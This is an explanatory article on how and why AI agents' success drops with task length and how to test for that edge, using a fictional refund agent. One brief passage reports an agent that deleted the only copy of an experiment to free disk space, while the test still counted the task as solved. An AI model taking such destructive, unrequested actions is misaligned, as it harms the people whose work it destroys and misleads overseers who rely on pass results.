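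The team took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, choosing those where GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They turned these into realistic assignments, which 41 models answered. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 and estimated how long each assignment would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without changes, and 60% of answers scored that high.

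To describe the effect of length, Mertens and colleagues use the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success chance p. With T as the human time in minutes, their fitted curve is:

- log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

This gives a success rate of about 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Making a task ten times longer lowers success by six to seven percentage points. Success clearly fell with task length in 11 of 22 occupational groups, and there was no clear relation in the other 11. Newer models were better by roughly the same amount at every length. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

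The slope was gentle, but even the best models reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes or less. If the refund agent has to get 95% of requests right, a nearly flat curve that starts at 70% is below the required level everywhere, so it has no edge where performance goes from acceptable to unacceptable.

The study also leaves out much of what makes an agent's work difficult. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, answers were limited to 700 words, and the models didn't have to open files, use other software or deal with people over several turns. A person may spend many hours of a ten-hour task collecting information, which the researchers had already done for the models. So agents may not show the same flat curve.

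### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own. The tasks are mainly software and research problems, and METR records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. This length is human working time, so an agent with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task much faster.

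This figure has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

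The most recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. Testers need both tasks an agent solves and tasks it fails to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) acknowledges that its suite has relatively few tasks the latest models can't do.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most unattended work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the formula is:

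- success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The exponent β sets how steeply success falls. At 80% success, (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so with t = 27 minutes and h = 289 minutes, β is about 0.58. The curve then reaches 95%, the level the shop needs, at a task length of about two minutes. This figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so its exact value is unreliable, but the edge for demanding uses is clearly far below five hours.

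METR's curves are much steeper than the one for workplace tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's earlier data as −1.08, compared with −0.27 for their own workplace data. Starting from 60%, a tenfold increase in length would lower success to about 34% on METR's tasks and 53% on the workplace tasks. Removing METR's very short tasks barely changed its slope, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks have more clear-cut solutions, such as finding a particular bug, while workplace tasks can have many acceptable answers.

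Clear-cut tasks may also make agents look better than they are in ordinary use. Lee notes that real work is often connected to other work and that people may disagree about whether it is finished. In a November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks the company's AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

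### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

An agent's success on longer tasks depends on how its risk of failure changes as it works. Statisticians call this risk the hazard, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. If the hazard falls, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. If it rises, the later parts of a long task need closer monitoring.

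Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces the debate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data fitted a constant hazard for each minute of human working time. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, and each agent would have a half-life h:

- success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Under this proposal, the 80% horizon would also be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would then be 93 minutes, far more than the 27 minutes on METR's curve.

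Ord revised this view in February 2026 and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on." Other analysts had fitted more flexible curves and found the same pattern.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes, the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. An agent then fails 26% of ten-minute tasks. Between 60 and 70 minutes, its average success rate falls only from 47.4% to 46.5%, a relative drop of 2%. The overall hazard seems to have fallen from 26% to 2% per ten minutes, but only because nearly all the tasks with the 10-minute half-life have failed by then, leaving mainly those with the 10-hour half-life.

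A hazard that rises within every task can produce the same curve if tasks differ enough. According to Zhao, a curve of METR's type is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard if its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 9%, so its curve doesn't show which kind of hazard produced it.

Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much more fragile than others. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard is rising, provided that several assumptions hold.

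Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer set, they did so for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

The test assumes, among other things, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, only longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. Longer tasks may be harder in ways that human completion time does not measure. Zhao concludes that researchers need to run agents on the same task at several lengths. Apple did this with its puzzles, but METR's collection of separate tasks doesn't allow it.

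### How abrupt limits average to a gentle slope

The repeated runs also help explain how performance can collapse suddenly while averages fall gradually. According to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites, about 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that a model solved a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. If the runs had been independent, only about 60% would have been unanimous. An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length is therefore closer to one that always solves half the tasks than to one that has an even chance on each. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on the business tasks described earlier, solving nearly half of them on all twenty attempts.

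A shared technical fault might also make runs that METR launched together agree. Zhao found no clear sign of this, but the test would often have missed a modest effect.

A small example shows the effect of averaging such tasks. Suppose the shop gives its agent ten kinds of office work, from refunds to reconciling accounts, each with short and long versions. On the first kind, the agent always succeeds at tasks that would take a clerk 1 minute or less and always fails at longer ones. The limit is 2 minutes for the second kind and 4 for the third, and it doubles with each kind until it reaches 512 minutes for the tenth. All ten kinds are equally common at every length.

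| Length of task, in a clerk's time | Kinds of work the agent can do | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 8 minutes | 7 | 70% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 3 | 30% |
| 512 minutes | 1 | 10% |

Performance on each kind of work drops abruptly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer, but the average across all kinds falls by only ten points each time task length doubles. A tenfold increase in length lowers the average by about 33 points, not far from the 26-point drop on METR's tasks.

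The slope of the average depends on how widely the limits are spread. If all ten were between 30 and 60 minutes, the average would fall from 100% to 0% within a single doubling. This may partly explain why the nine-puzzle study found such a steep drop. Utsho and colleagues matched the levels so that each would be about equally demanding on every puzzle, which tends to bring the limits together. The workplace tasks came from almost every type of occupation, so their limits could be far apart.

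The same reasoning may explain the workplace results. For the best models of mid-2024, the curve fitted by Mertens and colleagues falls from a 67% success rate on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days. If every kind of task had an abrupt limit, 33% of them would be too hard for these models even at six minutes, 44% would still be within reach at five days, and only 23% would have their limit in between. But a gradual decline on every task would produce the same average. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the study did not test the same task at several lengths or have one model attempt it repeatedly.

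The shop's agent has a 50% time horizon of 32 minutes because, at about that length, it always completes five kinds of job and never completes the other five. If the shop requires 95% success and looks only at the average, it will limit the agent to one-minute tasks, when it could also safely assign half of the 32-minute tasks if it knew the agent's limit for each kind of work.

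## Why success can drop suddenly

Researchers have proposed several causes for sudden drops in success. Small errors can add up over many steps, one mistake can lead to others, and an agent can stray from the usual way of doing a task. The agent's training may not have covered the case, or the scoring may give no credit for a nearly correct result. These causes can act together, and they call for different remedies.

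### How small errors add up

Per-step accuracy, p, is the chance that an agent performs one step of a longer task correctly. If every step has the same chance and a single error ruins the task, the formula has the same form as pass^k, with steps in place of repeated attempts:

- success rate over n steps = p^n

Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate:

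- reachable length = ln(s) / ln(p)

Suppose the refund agent performs each of its six steps correctly 99% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.99^6, or 94.1%, just short of the 95% that the shop requires. On a five-step task, the same agent would meet the requirement with a success rate of 95.1%. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step would double the maximum task length that meets the requirement, from five steps to ten.

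The length of task an agent can complete also depends heavily on the required success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.999, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. For a 95% chance, the task can have at most 51 steps, and for a 99% chance, at most 10. This is the half-life model from the previous section, counted in steps instead of minutes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it extends the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. The paper presents this as an illustration, because real agents' accuracy is not constant and they sometimes correct themselves.

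### How the choice of axis creates a cliff

In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves grows so fast (2^n − 1 for n disks) that compounding alone can produce a cliff. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per move would have these success rates:

| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

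Nothing about the agent changes between 7 disks and 12. It makes one slip per thousand moves throughout.

The table shows that even an agent that follows the right procedure with rare slips would collapse within a few disks, so abrupt collapse doesn't reliably show that a model relies on brittle rules of thumb. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for this puzzle but interpret abrupt collapse that way, and they expect genuine step-by-step reasoning to decline gradually.

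Errors compounding at a constant rate do not fully explain Apple's results either. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by then, the same accuracy per move would give 58% success on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly, so the chance of error per move was probably higher on the larger one.

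### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never recovers from an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against both assumptions. The researchers collected 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, tasks in a text terminal, and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution.

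Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. In 38.5%, they never detected the error. Let r be the chance of recovering after a first mistake. For a short task, the success rate becomes:

- success rate = p^n + (1 − p^n) × r

If the refund agent recovered as often as the agents in these runs, its success rate over six steps would rise from 94.1% to 95.9%, enough to meet the shop's requirement.

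Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends on the feedback it gets. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment returned useful feedback, such as an error message. Agents operating computers more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. If a refund tool sends £40 to the wrong place and confirms the payment, the agent gets no feedback that anything went wrong.

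Accuracy also varied. In the software and computer runs, a step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of this clustering may come from differences between runs. A weak model on a hard task makes errors throughout, so errors would cluster in the pooled data even if no error caused another.

When errors cluster, the average success rate per step is misleading, as it is for repeated attempts. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes about 35% of ten-step tasks without a mistake if its errors are independent, but 90% if they all fall in the same tenth of tasks.

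### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by planting errors. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out the instructions.

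Almost all the models got the first addition right, but the best model in this part of the experiment, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy was near-perfect at the start. The team also graded each turn separately, checking whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier errors did not count again. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the conversation went on.

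Accuracy might fall over a long conversation because length alone makes it harder to process, or because the model imitates its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, an effect they call "self-conditioning".

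Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but earlier errors still affected them. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. A plausible reason is that language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

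Models that reasoned before each answer were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. For Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

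Self-conditioning cannot explain a model's first mistake, because until then its history contains none. If one error ruins the task, the run has already failed by the time the effect begins. The effect matters when an agent could still recover, or when it does many separate jobs in one conversation. If the refund agent serves fifty customers without clearing its history, a mistake with the third could make mistakes with later customers more likely. Starting a new conversation for each customer removes that risk. In the running-sum test, keeping only the most recent turns helped similarly, since the model needed only the latest total.

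Reasoning models are not fully immune to errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on problems that came with one or two wrong solutions, which the models were told to check before writing their own. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics. On 13 hard problems from the AIME 2025 contest, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 51.9% to 18.8%. The strongest models lost little or nothing on some other problem sets.

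The result probably differs from the running-sum test because a wrong draft contains an approach to the same problem that the model may be drawn to follow, while an old total has no bearing on the next number it has to look up. In a number puzzle where the team could compare the structure of solutions, answers written after seeing a wrong draft resembled that draft more than answers written from scratch did. Most models still did worse when told explicitly that the draft was wrong. This suggests that deleting an agent's failed attempt may work better than labelling it as failed.

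Models also treat errors differently depending on where they appear. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely pointed out a wrong claim in their own reasoning, but did so much more often when the same text appeared as a message from a user or a tool. These results count only explicit corrections, and the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Presenting the text as a message therefore led models to point out more errors but did not improve their final answers.

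### Departure from the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines why the same model succeeds at a task on one run and fails on another. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times, using tools for applications such as calendars, online shops and databases. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded all three times, 65.0% failed all three times and 22.5% had mixed results.

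Lee compares successful and failed runs within the mixed group. The model and the task are the same on both sides of each comparison, so neither a stronger model nor an easier task can explain the difference. The usual path for a task is the set of tools that appear in more than half of its successful runs. To avoid circularity, Lee leaves out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's closeness to the path is a ratio called the Jaccard similarity:

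- closeness = tools in both the run and the usual set / tools in either one

Suppose successful refunds normally use four tools, one each for the order, the payment record, the refund and the message. An agent that skips the payment record and calls a store-credit tool instead shares three of the five tools used across both, an overlap of 0.6.

Successful runs were on average 0.060 closer to the usual path than failed runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with a success rate about five percentage points higher. The gap was not clear in the first half of a run, became detectable three-quarters of the way through, and was largest at the end. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual than the baseline of 18.1%.

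Lee concludes that random choices gradually carry an agent off course and that this drift causes the failure. Chance must have separated the runs in some way, but the design does not show that leaving the usual path caused the failures. An agent that misreads a file may start trying other tools because its work is already going badly, and the gap between runs would then appear late, as it did. A run that ends early also misses the tools used in the final steps. Lee checked that differences in run length did not explain the result, but acknowledges that an unobserved event could affect both the path and the outcome.

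The proposed remedy is also untested. Lee calculates that if the third of runs furthest from the usual path were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that restarted runs would stay as close to the path as successful runs do, and that staying close causes success.

Such drift can explain only a minority of the failures in this benchmark. By the counts above, about 15% of failed runs came from a model that solved the same task on another attempt. With only three attempts, the true share of tasks that a model can sometimes solve is probably higher. The measure also misses errors within a normal sequence of tools. When the refund agent sends all £40 of a split payment to the card, it calls exactly the usual tools and scores a perfect 1.0.

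### Gaps in training

The split payment may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Commercial training data are secret, so researchers study this explanation by training small models on data they made themselves.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moved the first letter to the end. The models had to write out the intermediate result before the answer. Their accuracy was 100% on combinations of operations from their training but fell to 0.01% on a new combination of the same two operations.

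Changing the length had an equally sharp effect. Models trained only on strings of four letters got every string of three or five letters wrong, and tended to add or remove letters to bring the length back to four. But accuracy fell steadily, rather than collapsing, when the team corrupted a growing share of the question with random symbols.

Further training restored much of the lost performance. The models quickly learned the new combination even when only about 1.5 in 10,000 training examples showed it. The edge in these experiments therefore depended more on what the models had been trained on than on what they were able to learn.

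Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a change in the mix of tasks can raise the average error rate. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and sampling error is negligible, the limit is:

- new error rate ≤ old error rate + 2 × distance between the two mixes

The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each kind of request's share. When gift-card refunds rise from 5% to 20% of the shop's requests, the distance is 0.15, so the overall error rate can rise by at most 30 points. In the earlier example, it rose by about 9 points. This limit does not predict a collapse, and it does not limit the error rate on any single kind of request.

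These models were small by current standards, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were trained only on letter puzzles. Two larger open-weight models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on the same puzzles. A leading model is trained on so many kinds of task that far fewer requests are new to it. The experiments show that a gap in training can cause a sudden drop in success, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial agents.

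In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gaps in released models. They changed the numbers in school mathematics problems but kept the required steps the same, and avoided very large numbers. On GSM8K, a widely used problem set, three open-weight models lost 12 to 26 points. On two simpler sets, they mostly stayed near or above 98%. Compounding cannot explain the loss, because the number of steps did not change. But the test started from problems that a model had already answered correctly, so some of the drop could be chance variation that rerunning the original problems would also have revealed.

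### Practice on tasks that a program can check

After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This is easiest when a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. The training may therefore make models much better at checkable tasks without improving related skills as much.

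Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when such practice extends a model's abilities. They trained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range raised the success rate of single attempts but not pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts). The models became more reliable at problems they could already solve.

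Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20 operations. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the models almost never solved them and so received hardly any reward.

Familiarity with the subject also mattered. The models had seen problems of every length about animals in a zoo, but few or none about teachers in a school. Any school problems in the original training were of the simplest kind. Later practice on school problems failed when they had made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. In another experiment, where the school problems covered the full range of lengths, 0.1% was enough.

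A commercial agent could develop a sudden drop in success in the same way. If its developer rewards it for thousands of simulated refunds, checked against a database, but split payments are missing or so hard that the agent never gets one right, training would improve its handling of ordinary refunds but not of split payments. This is an inference from models with only 100 million parameters.

### All-or-nothing scoring

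Some sudden drops come from the way testers count success. In the letter puzzles, accuracy fell from 100% to 0.01% on new combinations because only a perfect solution counted. The same solutions scored 0.69 on a measure of overlap with the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. For strings of three and five letters, accuracy was zero, but the overlap scores were 0.55 and 0.62, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues used a similarly strict standard, in which every intermediate step and the final answer had to be right. They also measured how much probability the models assigned to the correct solution. By this second measure, the improvement from practice shrank gradually as problems got further from the practised range, while the strict scores differed much more sharply.

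The arithmetic is the same as for compounding, although the parts of a result need not follow one another. Suppose an agent fills in a form with 50 fields, and the form is valid only if all of them are right:

| Accuracy per field | Valid forms |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When the share of fields an agent fills in correctly rises from 90% to 99.9%, a tester who counts valid forms instead sees the agent go from useless to dependable.

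A drop in success that depends on the scoring rule can still affect users. A refund for the right order and amount fails if it goes to the wrong account. Much of an agent's work passes or fails as a whole in this way, including making payments and writing programs that have to run. Drafts are different because a clerk can correct one wrong line and keep the rest.

The shop's required success rate adds another pass-or-fail threshold. At the costs given earlier, an unattended agent with 96% success earns the shop 60p per request on average, and one with 94% success loses it 60p. The average return changes gradually with the success rate, but the decision whether to use the agent unattended changes at 95%. Recording partial scores as well would show the shop earlier that the success rate for a kind of request is falling towards that level.

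A passing result can also hide a failure. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test still counted the task as solved.

### How to tell which cause is at work

An engineer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
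|---|---|---|
| Errors adding up | The number of similar steps | The logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line |
| Mistakes leading to more mistakes | The share of errors in a history of fixed length | Later steps get worse as errors increase |
| Departure from the usual path | Restart a random half of the runs that stray | Restarted runs succeed more often than the others |
| Gap in training | The content of the task, with the same number of steps | Success falls on the unfamiliar kind and recovers after a few examples |
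| All-or-nothing scoring | Score each part of the result separately | Partial scores decline smoothly |

The logarithm of p^n is n × ln(p), so plotting it against n gives a straight line when p is constant. If the line bends downwards on a single kind of task, accuracy per step is falling as the task goes on. Mixing different kinds of task would make the test unreliable, as it does with METR's curves.

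In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs, planning and memory errors, such as forgetting a restriction given at the start, made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer. If errors simply compounded over more steps, failures of every kind would increase, so the growing share suggests that long tasks also place particular demands on planning and memory.

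Reading the logs helps, but there are usually too many for people to read. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort failures into seven broad categories, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a trial set of 40 runs. Finding the step where a run first went wrong is much harder. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and the best one found that step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer runs.

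The gift-card refund shows how these tests narrow down the cause. It takes the same six steps as an ordinary refund, so compounding cannot explain why the agent's success rate falls from 98% to 40% when a gift card is involved. No mistake comes before the payment record, and the agent calls the usual tools. Separate scores for the order, total, confirmation and destination would show that only the destination is wrong. If the agent has a tool for refunding gift cards, the remaining possible causes are a gap in training and an unclear policy. To distinguish them, the shop could test a clearer rule on one random set of requests and the same rule with several worked examples on another. If the rule alone fixes the problem, the policy's wording was probably at fault, but if the agent improves only with the examples, a gap in training is more likely.

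## Finding the edge by testing

An engineer has to find the cases that fail before looking for the cause. The shop can't locate them from its average success rate of 96.9%, so it has to test each kind of request separately and look for the point where success drops below the required 95%.

### A test procedure

The search has seven steps:

1. Define success and set the required rate.
2. List the kinds of request in real traffic, using the logs.
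3. Split them by features that might affect success, such as the method of payment.
4. Test far more of the rare kinds than their share of traffic would give.
5. Start from a case the agent handles well and change one feature at a time until success falls.
6. Repeat some of the tests to see whether the results are stable.
7. Record the limit, together with the versions of the model, instructions and tools.

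The shop would run these tests in a copy of its systems, so no money moves. A program can compare the final database with the correct result and check the log for the customer's confirmation.

Teams can find features to test by asking clerks, reading the written policy and reviewing past complaints. Changes in neighbouring systems matter too. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends simulating tool failures, breakdowns between cooperating agents, and disrupted business processes. Teams most often miss the disrupted processes, because every component still responds and monitoring shows no fault. For example, the shop's warehouse might start writing delivery dates in a different format, and the agent might misapply the 30-day limit.

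For a numerical feature, such as the number of items in a return, the tester can double the number until the agent fails, then narrow the gap. If the agent handles eight items but fails with sixteen, the next test uses twelve. This method assumes that larger returns are harder. Some puzzles get easier as they grow, so the tester should check the assumption with a few cases on either side of the apparent edge.

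Changing one feature at a time can miss failures that need two features together. The agent may handle a discounted bundle and a payment split between two bank cards, but fail when an order has both, because it has to divide the money twice. Six features make 15 pairs, so the shop would test the pairs that are common, expensive to get wrong or plausibly linked.

### How many tests are enough

If an agent's failure rate is f, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly:

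- highest plausible failure rate = 3/n

If an agent passes 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about 1% of the time, because an agent that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

A random sample of 1,000 of the shop's requests would contain only about 20 rare ones. Even if the agent handled all 20 correctly, its failure rate on rare requests could be as high as 14%. To collect 300 rare requests by random sampling, the shop would have to test about 15,000 requests. It could run far fewer tests by picking rare requests out of the logs, where they accumulate at 20 a day, or by writing new ones.

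Insisting on zero failures also rejects many good agents. If the agent's true success rate is 99%, comfortably above the shop's requirement, it has only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. Allowing a few failures in a larger set of tests is fairer to the agent and just as strict about the requirement. These are the numbers of tests needed for each kind of request, at 95% confidence:

| Success rate to be shown | No failures | At most 1 failure | At most 2 failures |
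|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If up to two failures are allowed in 124 tests, the agent that succeeds 99% of the time passes 87% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who adds tests after each failure until the total looks acceptable will eventually approve agents that are not good enough.

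Far fewer tests can rule out a kind of request. If the true success rate were 95%, four or more failures in 20 tests would happen less than 2% of the time. The shop can therefore start with 20 tests of each kind and focus further testing on the kinds it hasn't ruled out.

Oversampling unusual requests distorts the agent's average success rate. If the shop tests equal numbers of ordinary, less usual and rare requests, the agent will succeed in 73% of the tests, although it gets 96.9% of real requests right. To estimate the real average, the shop has to weight the success rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of traffic.

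Published experiments often use too few tests to show where the success rate drops. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a game in which an agent collects three keys and leaves through a door. The agent sees only part of the grid, some of what it sees is wrong, and the rules can change during play. With all these complications turned on, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on a 6×6 grid, 28% on 8×8 and 38% on 10×10.

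Each figure comes from 50 games, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The recovery on the largest grid could easily be chance, and so could some of the changes in ranking between grid sizes that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise. To isolate causes, they switched off every complication and varied one factor at a time, which is the right design for finding an edge. But they ran only five games per setting, and an agent that wins all five could still have a failure rate of 45%.

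### Why repeating one task does not replace testing more tasks

Running one refund request 300 times shows how reliable the agent is on that request, but gives almost no information about how it will handle the next customer's. Most agents solve a given task either nearly always or almost never, so further runs of the same task mostly repeat the first result.

The value of repeats depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 if a second run is as uncertain as a new task, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. For T tasks with K runs each, the equivalent number of independent tests is:

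- effective tests = T × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the shop runs 60 refund requests five times each, for 300 runs in total. If ρ is 0.8, the runs are worth about 71 independent tests, and if ρ is 1, they are worth 60. A tester who counted them as 300 independent tests would think a clean result showed 99% reliability, when it might show only 95%. The same problem arises when someone makes 300 test cases by changing the names and prices in a handful of templates.

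Repeated runs are still useful because they are the only way to estimate pass^k, and they show which requests the agent always fails and which it fails only sometimes. The shop can send the first group to clerks, but it needs to check every request of the second kind. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to run many different tasks once and then repeat a random selection of them.

### Applying the procedure to the refund agent

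The shop begins with the cracked kettle, which is a whole order paid with one card, and varies the payment and the type of offer. It tests each variation on 20 different orders. If there are fewer than four failures, it runs 124 new tests and accepts at most two failures. The results below are invented, like the shop:

| Kind of request | Failures in first 20 | Failures in next 124 | Who handles it |
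|---|---|---|---|
| One card, whole order | 0 | 1 | Agent |
| Two bank cards | 0 | 1 | Agent |
| One item from a bundle with a fixed discount | 1 | 2 | Agent |
| One item from a three-for-two offer | 17 | not run | Clerk |
| One card, since expired | 2 | 9 | Clerk, for now |
| Bank card and gift card | 12 | not run | Clerk |

The table shows why the agent fails on some less usual requests. The agent can divide a fixed discount between items, but not a discount that disappears when the customer returns one of them. Before the test, returns with either kind of discount counted as bundle returns. Separating the two kinds lets the agent handle most bundle returns unattended, even though its success rate on all of them together was only 90%.

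The result for expired cards is inconclusive. Nine failures in 124 tests mean a success rate of 93%, but the true rate could be slightly above or below 95%. The shop can run more tests or leave these requests with clerks, depending on how many such requests it gets. If 20 kinds of request all had a true success rate of exactly 95%, about one would pass by luck, so a shop that tests many kinds also needs to do some follow-up in live use.

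A useful record of the limit would state that the agent can refund orders paid with one valid card or two bank cards, including fixed-discount bundles, with a success rate of at least 95%. It would also give the date, the number of tests and failures, and the exact configuration. If the shop then rewrites the agent's instructions to fix three-for-two returns, it needs new orders for the next test, because instructions tuned until the agent passes a particular set of cases may work on few others.

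### Princeton's reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest test so far of how agents respond to small changes in their conditions. They used twelve scores to measure four aspects of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong.

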